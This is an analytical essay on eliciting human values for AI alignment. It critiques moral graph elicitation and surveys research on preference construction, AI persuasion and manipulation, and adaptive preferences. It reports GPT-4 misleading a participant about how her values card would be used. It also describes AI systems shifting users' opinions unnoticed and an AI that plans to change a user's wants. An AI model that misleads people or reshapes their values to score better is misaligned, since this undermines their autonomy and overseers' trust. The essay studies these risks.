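The questions keep returning to real choices because Klingefjord and colleagues think this makes a value harder to invent. People learn what a value directs their attention to by acting on it repeatedly, so a rousing speech or pressure from friends can't easily supply those details. Their argument is about well-meaning people who repeat a slogan, and they leave malicious participants to later work.

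After GPT-4 collects a set of attentional policies, it checks that they are constitutive and writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for revisions. The woman's card might be titled "Dependable care" and list changes in her father's voice, tasks her mother can hand over without asking, and signs that the family is sharing the work fairly.

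The system first looked for an existing card with practically the same policies as the one from a participant's own conversation. If it found one, it showed the participant that card instead and asked how well it fitted. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

They also publish one conversation in full. The participant had chosen the question about abortion, and their software rated her opening message the most ideological of all those on that question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. GPT-4 asked for a personal story, and she replied with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered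 being scared and not considering the full outcome. She now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance.

This is a remarkable change in a few messages, and most opinion surveys would never have reached the story. The card that followed is less impressive. Under the card, titled "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned, and omits her remark about how others would feel. She approved the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 answered that the card would guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, which was misleading because the project aimed to produce a single model for everybody. She repeated her condition, and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, but the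 transcript shows no change to the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues treat the conversation as a success because it brought out what she attends to. But her first message was about what abortion does to someone else, and a card that lists what one person attends to when choosing has no obvious place for that. The instructions for rating ideology even counted strong judgements about other people's lives as a sign of ideology. A participant who believed that nobody may force a woman to continue a pregnancy would face the same difficulty. The team's first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), concedes in a note that a rule does not always have a value beneath it. When it doesn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person.

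### Stories about becoming wiser

A chatbot can't work out from a collection of cards alone what to do when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues decided against choosing the most popular value or averaging the values. People live in different circumstances, so a value that suits a single person in a city may not suit someone with a family of twelve. People also revise their values as they learn, and an average would lose what the most experienced people had found out.

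Klingefjord and colleagues instead ask which values are wiser. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other one there. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or it may balance the old value with something else that matters, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the woman has always tried to do what people expect of a good daughter, and then begins to choose by whether her parents can count on her. She may find that this was what she had cared about all along. If she lost interest in the matter and took up painting, Klingefjord and colleagues would call that a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom.

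Few people could apply this definition to two cards without help, so GPT-4 wrote a short story for each comparison. It first grouped values that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For a pair, it then worked out what both values were about, what had become clear about the first, and how the items on the first card applied to the second. In one story, someone who used to instil discipline to encourage personal growth and a sense of achievement realises that curiosity can drive both more powerfully.

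Each participant read three stories that the system had selected as close to their own value, and said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain. They did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because both seemed important and neither replaced the other.

The system added a link to the graph when most voters agreed. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, it discarded a possible link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were spread too widely across wiser, less wise, unrelated and unsure.

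### How a vote travels through the graph

To find the winning values for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. Each link runs from the less wise value to the wiser one and passes on part of the first value's score. In a simple version, the score of a value v is

S(v) = (1 − d) + d · Σ S(u) / L(u)

The sum covers every value u that links to v, L(u) is the number of links from u, and d is a constant, usually 0.85.

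Three values could guide someone with ageing parents. B is doing what people expect of a daughter, A is being someone her parents can count on, and D is building an arrangement the whole family can keep up. One group of voters judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, but nobody compares D with B.

- B has no links pointing to it, so it scores 0.15.
- A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28.
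- D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28, or about 0.39.

In a simple count, A and D would tie with one link each. PageRank puts D first because D receives part of the support for A. If we remove the judgement that A is wiser than B, A falls to 0.15 and D to 0.28, so people who voted for A over B also raised D's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world for the best person they know and then following the referrals.

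The inference can be wrong, though. A voter might think it wiser to be dependable than to meet expectations, and still reject D because a rota would leave her father with strangers at night. PageRank would still count her vote in D's favour. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a degree of transitivity, but think their results support this assumption for at least one step.

### The trial with 500 Americans

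OpenAI funded the trial. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

97% of participants reached a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair. Three quarters gained respect for the other participants. People whose first messages sounded like slogans were just as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. These are very good results for a fifteen-minute interview on subjects like abortion.

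The researchers also ran two exercises with 300 people each on Pol.is, the platform that Collective Constitutional AI used, and their own method scored higher on every relevant question. This comparison doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. The interview participants had a long, attentive conversation about what mattered to them, while the Pol.is participants voted on comments. People might well rate a good interview highly whatever happened to their answers afterwards.

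The 89% figure for fairness comes from showing each participant their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asking whether their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix presents the figure as how often people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, while the paper's abstract presents it as the share of people who thought the final moral graph was fair. But a participant could easily accept the position of their own value without having a view on the other 84. The answers are also weak support for transitivity, because participants didn't compare the two neighbours with each other.

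All of these ratings concern the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute notes that participants had not used a model trained on the graph, and expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over from one question to another. They showed participants six cards, drawn from all three questions, and asked which would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants selected cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that the values generalise.

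The result could also mean that the cards are so general that they suit almost any request for advice. A difference was also harder to detect because the system started from popular and recent cards and then picked those closest to the participant's own value. If values depend as much on circumstances as Klingefjord and colleagues believe, one might expect at least a slight preference for cards written for the question at hand. They could answer that the contexts in the graph are narrower than the three questions. For example, "When advising someone in distress" could apply to the girl or the parent. As further evidence, they offer a conversation in which GPT-4 uses the winning cards sensibly with a researcher playing the parent of a child who doesn't want to take his medication.

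They also checked whether the method brings out expertise as more people take part. They found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these contained 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As votes accumulated, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. The researchers had hoped for this result, but it concerns one value and one question, and most people with this experience had put forward other values.

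### Can a well-written story sway the vote?

GPT-4 wrote the cards, grouped the values for comparison, and wrote the stories on which people voted. It was told to make each transition seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so when participants agree that the person in a story became wiser, they may be responding partly to how the story was written. The parenting story could easily be reversed, so that a mother relies on her son's curiosity until she sees him give up everything he starts, and realises that he needs discipline to achieve anything. If voters approved of that story too, their votes would be little evidence that moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom.

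Klingefjord and colleagues list as a limitation that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with accounts of real changes of mind from participants' conversations. This would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to choose which stories to show.

Participants at least approved their cards, which is some protection, though the interviewer's questions may have influenced what they approved. In the published conversation, GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the same words. Approval is also weak evidence of accuracy, as Wojtowicz and colleagues' film study showed.

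Her card also shows how much can depend on the word "wiser". It ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as less ideological than her starting point. But she had said that the Bible tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance, and someone who believes that could see the move from scripture to conscience as a loss.

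### Disagreements that drop out

The researchers give several reasons why a graph on such divisive subjects came out coherent. Some conflicts are between slogans rather than values, some disappear when each value applies in a different context, and some can be settled by a third value that both sides consider wiser. The researchers leave out the remaining conflicts, which arose about 4% of the time. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and only two were eliminated because of disagreement about their direction. The researchers also found one small cycle, in which the judgements about which value was wiser formed a loop, and ignored its links.

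These numbers measure only the disagreement that remained when people voted. The interview had already turned political positions into personal criteria, and the stories compared only values that GPT-4 had flagged as possible versions of one another, so people would seldom have compared two fundamentally opposed values. The low rate of conflict therefore partly results from the method. The institute is fairly careful here. It reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values a chatbot should use in its reply, but still differed on abortion itself.

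Klingefjord and colleagues say the method can't resolve questions that are really about power, where one side wins only if the other loses. They expect such questions to show up as cycles, and suggest handling them with separate models for different people or an ordinary vote. Three prompts can't show how common these questions are, which someone building a chatbot for a divided country would want to know.

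Some critics doubt that agreement would prove much. In *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, an online forum discussion, one commenter asked what would happen if people had the wrong values and could not recognise it. Another argued that combining people's judgements won't help if each person perceives value poorly. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method cannot go beyond the wisdom people already have. They do without a final standard and treat moral learning as a series of steps, each an improvement on the last. Someone in the forum replied to the critics by asking how they knew their own values were right, which is a fair question but gives no reason to trust the majority either.

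### Other countries and trained models

The researchers say they used only Americans because of cost, and that they don't yet know how the interview would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the institute hoped to run the process worldwide with 100 cases instead of three, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. Neither the 2024 paper nor the follow-up that Edelman and colleagues published in December 2025 reports a replication or a run in another country. The follow-up, which all three original researchers co-wrote, still relies on the American trial and lists as an open question whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations.

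Klingefjord and colleagues describe how developers could train a model on a moral graph. At each point in a conversation, the system would identify the context and look up the highest-ranked value for it. People or another model would then rate possible replies by the attentional policies on that value's card, and training would favour the highly rated replies.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, labels passages of its replies with the attentional policies behind them. In the example on its information page, a sentence about the rush of extreme sports has a label about feeling fully alive. The model uses the same format as the cards, but the policies in its training data came from a language model's reasoning about users' situations, not from the 500 participants.

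Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper in *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for work of this kind. The model came out without a paper, and the final grant report gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, includes a large artificial moral graph for training as work in progress. None of these documents describes a model trained on a graph that people built, so we still can't tell from the trial's high ratings whether anyone would want to use such a model.

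### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues make the interview part of a larger programme, which they call thick models of value. These are representations of values that build in some account of what values are and how they fit together. Besides the preference models discussed earlier, they criticise writing values as plain text in prompts and lists of principles. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether it should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. If the developers add "but be safe" after an accident elsewhere, the chatbot might begin to refuse to give any medical advice.

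They argue that follow-up questions alone can't get an interview from slogans to values, because a model without any account of what a value is can't tell when it has found one. Several of the assistants in the last section could ask good questions about articles or flights, but they had no such account and so had no way to recognise "Family comes first" as a slogan.

The programme offers four ways to add the missing structure. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, as the interview does when it excludes instrumental criteria. They can require a value or norm to be connected to something people really do, such as a practice a community accepts. They can ask whether it serves a basic function, as honesty does by remaining useful from many points of view. Or they can require it to improve on an earlier value, as the votes on stories do. Moral Graph Elicitation combines the first and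 last ways, and Edelman and colleagues present it as their main worked example.

They also extend the idea from single conversations to shared norms and institutions. An AI moderator that understood why a community has a rule against slurs might stop banning minority users who have reclaimed one. In negotiations, AI agents could make commitments based on values, which would cover situations a contract doesn't mention. An intermediary could bargain for thousands of customers and pay a company according to how much it benefits them by their own standards. A moral graph could guide AI representatives that negotiate for the public when events move too fast for a poll.

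Edelman and colleagues concede that most of this is still a proposal, and their open questions include foundational ones. They ask how anyone could measure benefits such as meaningful work without inviting manipulation, and how AI representatives could stay democratically legitimate when they act too quickly for people to oversee. They also ask whether values from an interview can reliably guide an AI agent in ways the person would endorse. In the woman's case, an assistant would have to apply a card about her father's voice and her family's share of the work to an offer of two days a week at home, and reach an answer she would accept as hers.

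## Does questioning reveal values or create them?

The interview in the last section assumes that the woman already cares about something that good questions can bring out. But she may not have thought about what she listens for on a bad night with her father before the assistant asks. She might work out an answer on the spot, and a different question might have led her to a different answer.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied this possibility under the name "constructed preference". *Constructive Alignment* draws on their work to claim that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that the wording and the options offered affect the result. If so, anyone who elicits a preference also helps to form it.

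### Choosing, pricing and framing

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known experiments used gambles. Suppose one gamble gives a nine-in-ten chance of £10 and another gives a one-in-ten chance of £90. Both pay £9 on average. Many people pick the first when asked to choose, but set a higher price on the second when asked to sell. No single ranking of the gambles can produce both answers. The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price, and on the chance of winning when choosing. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that this reversal came from careless experiments, but they found it in their own experiments too.

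An assistant could easily cause a reversal of this kind. If it asked the woman how much more the new post would have to pay for her to leave her job, she might say £8,000. The post pays £10,000 more, so an assistant relying on that answer would accept it. If the assistant instead asked which life she would choose, she might say she would stay.

Wording can matter even when the type of question stays the same. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, cited in *Constructive Alignment*, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival than about mortality, although the probabilities were identical. The Many Labs project, which repeated classic psychology experiments in 36 samples in 2014, also found a framing effect, though a weaker one than the original. The assistant could tell the woman that her parents cope six days a week or that they fail to cope on one. Giving her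 both versions would at least let her notice if her answer changed.

These effects replicate well, but they don't show that people have no values before someone asks. The two gambles above are equally good on average, so a small influence can change which one someone prefers. A person could be inconsistent about gambles and still be quite sure that she won't leave her father alone at night.

### Defending an answer one never gave

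Experiments on choice blindness test whether people notice when someone swaps the outcome of their choice. In the first, from 2005, students looked at pairs of women's faces, picked the more attractive one and explained why. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. The UCF Pressbooks textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 students noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

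Few people care much which of two strangers looks better, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly attached to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, two of which now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state ought not to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain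 three of their answers, including those to the two reversed statements.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at once or when the researchers questioned them afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters judged the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their first answer on at least one statement. The average reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the answers participants failed to correct weren't lukewarm.

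The effect was weaker for strong opinions, although participants still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Politically active participants noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles. Participants who believed they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals. This suggests that involvement with a particular question protects people more than general conviction does. The woman's years of looking after her parents should therefore make her harder to mislead about their care than about, say, the value of ambition.

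Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains. It is less clear what the effect reveals about people's values. Participants in the park were reading from what looked like their own form, and the experimenter summarised each answer back to them, so they could reasonably assume they had misremembered. People also report more swaps when the experimenter seems incompetent, which fits this explanation. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, present evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

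It is also uncertain whether defending a choice changes what a person wants afterwards. Taya and colleagues mention experiments in which people liked the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it. In an older line of research, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting tends to rise in the second rating, but Johansson (2013) recounts a serious objection from Chen, who argued in 2008 that this could happen without any change of taste. First ratings are imprecise, and whoever picks one of two equally rated paintings probably liked it a little more from the start. According to *Constructive Alignment*, later research found real changes mostly where the first preference was weak or uncertain.

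These experiments raise a doubt about the values cards. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, participants were nearly always content with a merged card in place of their own, perhaps because the two were so similar. But people who will defend the reverse of their own opinion might also accept someone else's card. The researchers could test this by showing some participants a card with one item reversed.

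### Writing with an assistant that has opinions

Most people who use AI to write are trying to express a view they think they already hold. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and others asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for social media, others had one set up to argue against it, and a control group wrote without help. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

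Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' answers to a later survey moved towards the AI's position, and most did not realise it had influenced them. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because users write the biased view themselves.

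The woman might ask the assistant to help her write to her parents. If it completes "I have decided to" with "put my career first for once", she may come to believe a sentence she accepted because it was convenient. The experiments measured opinions on public questions soon after people had written about them, so they are indirect evidence about a decision like hers. They do suggest that warning her that the assistant may be biased won't be enough to prevent this.

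### Persuading people with facts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied AI systems instructed to change people's minds. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those from non-political chats. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved them by 4.6 points more, and no individual human had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

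The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the quantity of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Accuracy mattered less, as participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

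So an assistant that only gives the woman information can still persuade her. If it lists thirty facts about careers and five about her parents, all true, it may well move her towards leaving. Knowing her values could make it more persuasive, but the evidence on tailoring is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one group found messages more persuasive when AI matched them to a person's psychological profile, while earlier experiments by Hackenburg and others found only small effects.

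At a follow-up a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about opinions, but the woman has to reply in two weeks, and a shift that lasts until she posts the letter may be enough to change her answer. In a separate experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, conversation with an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the participants had already given the money.

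### Asking the assistant for a verdict

Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. A version of Claude rated each conversation for risks that the user would form false beliefs, hand over value judgements, or act against their own values, though its ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

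Severe cases of handing over value judgements, where someone trusts only the AI's moral guidance, made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds. Users who handed over value judgements almost always requested a verdict themselves, such as by asking whether they were in the wrong, and seldom objected to the answer. If the woman regularly asked whether she was a bad daughter and took the assistant's word for it, her conversations would probably count as moderate.

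Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which someone had adopted a judgement that wasn't authentically theirs. They could detect such a case only if the person recognised the harm in the same conversation, so the result means little. The evidence was clearer for actions, because some users sent messages the AI had drafted and then said the words weren't really theirs. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its assistant on such ratings could end up encouraging it to make judgements for users.

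The idea of an authentic value is harder to apply if people partly construct their values. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, as Carl Rogers believed about psychotherapy. This works for someone who sends a message and immediately feels that it doesn't reflect her values. It works less well for someone who has no settled view and forms one while talking to the assistant, because there may be no earlier judgement to compare it with.

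### When the help changes the standard

If an assistant can change what the woman wants, its designers have to decide which of her wants to judge it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem formally. In the standard model of a decision-making AI, a fixed reward function R scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a can change the world s and her state of mind together:

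(s, θ) → (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same event can then score well under one θ and badly under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every θ she could reach.

Suppose the assistant can either persuade the woman to care only for her career, or inform her about both options.

| | By her earlier wants | By her later wants |
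|---|---|---|
| Persuade her | 3 | 9 |
| Inform her | 6 | 6 |

The assistant should inform her if designers use her earlier wants (6 to 3), but persuade her if they use her later wants (9 to 6). Averaging the two sets of scores produces a tie, so giving slightly more weight to the later wants favours persuasion.

Another option is to judge each moment by what she wants at that moment. Suppose the scores are monthly, and persuasion changes her wants after the first month. Informing her leads 6 to 3 after one month, the options tie at 12 after two, and persuasion leads 21 to 18 after three. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He objects strongly at first but enjoys it afterwards, so converting him scores best if the system plans at least three steps ahead. More generally, they prove that in simple cases with two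 possible sets of wants, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if life after it can score higher on average than the best life without it.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent this. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the disappointment that follows. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained on clicks come closest to judging each moment by what the user wants at the time, while common ways of training chatbots on human ratings resemble judging by what the user wants later. People rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

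Always using the woman's earlier wants can also rule out changes that seem good. Suppose she takes the job on a three-month trial, makes friends, and finds that she can love her parents without organising her whole life around them. This also scores 3 by her earlier wants and 9 by her later ones, so an assistant that follows the earlier standard would advise against the trial for the same reason it advised against persuasion. It would also have to oppose therapy for someone who begins by endorsing the habits of thought that make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make an influence seem desirable, so we may not be able to choose the right standard from the numbers alone.

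Scoring an AI by what people wanted before it influenced them doesn't stop it from changing them. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI scored by that original ambition does best if it urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages objectionable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The most cautious is their own proposal, ParetoUD, which requires the AI's conduct to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the person could reach. If the woman would score 5 by both sets of wants without the assistant, it may inform her but not persuade her. It may not encourage the trial either, because 3 is less than 5. If she would score 7 by her earlier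 wants without the assistant, even informing her fails the test, so the assistant should say nothing.

### Conditions for acceptable influence

*Constructive Alignment* builds on this model, but treats influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and sets five conditions to keep it acceptable. Within these limits, the AI tries to improve the person's true wellbeing, which includes objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. The proposal therefore assumes part of a theory of wellbeing, although a designer could adopt the conditions without it. Each condition can be tested on the example of the assistant that persuades the woman to care only about her career.

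Epistemic integrity is the condition that comes closest to being checkable without a view of the good. It requires that the AI not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Someone could compare what the woman believes about the cost of a carer with actual prices, before and after she talks to the assistant. A similar comparison would show whether one-sided information had left her more mistaken about her parents' health, but only if someone had thought to ask about it. The condition deliberately excludes moral disagreement, though, and many relevant beliefs mix fact with judgement. For example, whether her parents would be "fine" without her depends partly on how lonely someone can be and still be fine.

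Inner coherence limits how much conflict the AI may cause between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Designers can measure conflict by how differently these would guide her choice. Suppose her identity as a daughter gives a 90% probability to staying and her career goals give 90% to leaving. The conflict is about 0.53 bits by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for entirely different ones. If the AI persuades her that only the career matters, both give 90% to leaving and the conflict falls to zero. A quick conversion could therefore meet the limit more easily than a trial in which she feels torn for three months. Designers can calculate conflict without a theory of the good life, but setting the limit requires one, because someone has to decide how much inner conflict is too much.

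A third condition, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back, should not much prefer that things had gone differently. An assistant could simply ask her, which seems respectful and requires no opinion about what she ought to say. But this is close to judging the influence by what she wants afterward, and someone who has been successfully persuaded would rate the result highly. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted distorted beliefs during their conversations kept believing them and expressed no regret. Her answer also depends on when she is asked, since she might approve of the move after a year and regret it after her father dies.

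Bounded influence limits how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from what they would otherwise have become. Experiments with a control group can estimate this shift for a population, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for opinions, but nobody can observe what this particular woman would have wanted without the assistant. A limit on the size of the change also applies equally to the persuasion and the trial. The measured change depends on the baseline, too. Without the assistant, she would still face her parents' expectations and her aunts' opinions, so using that baseline treats their influence as normal. *Constructive Alignment* allows other comparisons, such as a human tutor in education, and accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Deciding whether a daughter's sense of duty belongs in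 that category requires a judgment about how people should live.

The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, is that the AI should preserve or expand a person's future options when it is unsure what she wants. This is a reason to ask the employer for more time, and a reason not to convert her to a single ambition. The AI can often check whether an option remains open without deciding whether it is a good one. But the condition is harder to apply when she wants to close an option off. If she decides to promise her parents that she will stay, and the assistant discourages her in order to keep her options open, it is ranking flexibility above commitment.

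## Should an AI follow a person's present wants or those they would have after reflection?

Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she has never much wanted to leave home. An assistant that follows her present wants will help her decline the post. But she may have stopped wanting to leave years ago because leaving never seemed possible while her father needed care at night and her brother never helped. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, and they disagree about how much weight it deserves.

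### Wanting little because little is available

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, developed the idea in the early 1980s from the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfied preferences are all that matter, he loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. Elster objected that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

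The fable covers two cases. The fox may have a false belief about the grapes, which he could correct by tasting one, or he may have lost his appetite for them, which isn't a mistake. Similarly, the assistant can show the woman some listings if she dislikes the new city because she thinks rents there are twice what they are, but it has no false belief to correct if she has just lost interest in living anywhere else.

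Elster worried about adjustment that happens without the person noticing. He did not object to people training themselves to enjoy what they have, as the Stoics advised, because he saw this as planning one's own character. He also suggested that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity cannot explain why she wants to do it. The woman appears to pass this test, since she has already turned down two posts, but it is less clear how free she was to accept them when nobody else was going to sit up with her father.

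The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument, though he wrote more about contentment than about preferences. People who live with lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small things and to hope only for what seems possible, partly because this helps them survive. They may seem to be doing fairly well if judged by their happiness. One of Sen's examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen did not take this to mean that the widows were much healthier.

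Martha Nussbaum argued in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that people's preferences should not determine what governments owe them, because people can adapt their preferences to poor circumstances. She described Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life, for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion, and who seemed to accept this. Nussbaum wanted a standard that didn't depend on such acceptance, so she proposed a list of capabilities, or real opportunities, that everyone should have. However, LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to judging whether people's desires are fulfilled, in which case adaptation is a problem for it too.

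### Bargaining within bad options

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poverty, thinks outsiders often misread cases like that of a woman who eats last and least. The woman may know that she deserves as much as her husband, and may also have worked out that if she quarreled over food, she would lose the goodwill she relies on for shelter or her children's schooling. Her reasoning is sound but her options are poor, so an aid worker who tried to raise her self-esteem would do her little good.

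Khader still believes in intervention, and *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* sets out how and why public institutions should help oppressed people with adaptive preferences to flourish. She counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions hostile to it, and would probably change if the person examined it and experienced something better. The last condition gives the person a say, but the first still requires an account of basic flourishing. Khader accepts this and wants a minimal account that people from different cultures can work out together. An assistant that adopted her definition would therefore rely on a thin conception of the good.

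The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that the idea of adaptive preference is needed. On her account of constrained rational choice, someone like Jayamma has ordinary preferences and takes the best deal available. Jayamma would presumably take equal pay if anyone offered it, so a theory that measures well-being by satisfied preferences doesn't have to say that she is well off. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* objects that neither Baber nor Nussbaum can satisfactorily explain why some women still prefer a subordinate role after a small loan has given them means of their own. It looks for the explanation in recognition, the regard of other people, which these women may lose if they give up the role. The woman with the job offer could be in a milder version of this position if her family and neighbours think of her as the good daughter, since a higher salary won't replace their regard.

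People can also easily see adaptation where there is none. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that non-disabled people make this mistake when they hear disabled people say they are content and assume they have just got used to misfortune. Every preference forms under some limit on what is available, so an assistant that discounted all such preferences would have none left to follow. The assistant could ask the woman questions instead.

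| Question | If she is making the best of her options | If she has adjusted to them |
|---|---|---|
| What would you want if your brother took half the nights? | Her answer changes | She says it would make no difference, or can't imagine it |
| What would it cost you to ask him? | She can name the price, such as a quarrel that would upset her mother | It has never occurred to her to ask |
| Did you ever want to leave, and what happened to that wish? | She still has it, but the costs are too high | It faded around the time her father fell ill |
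| What do you think life there would be like? | Her picture is roughly accurate | Her picture is worse than the facts support |

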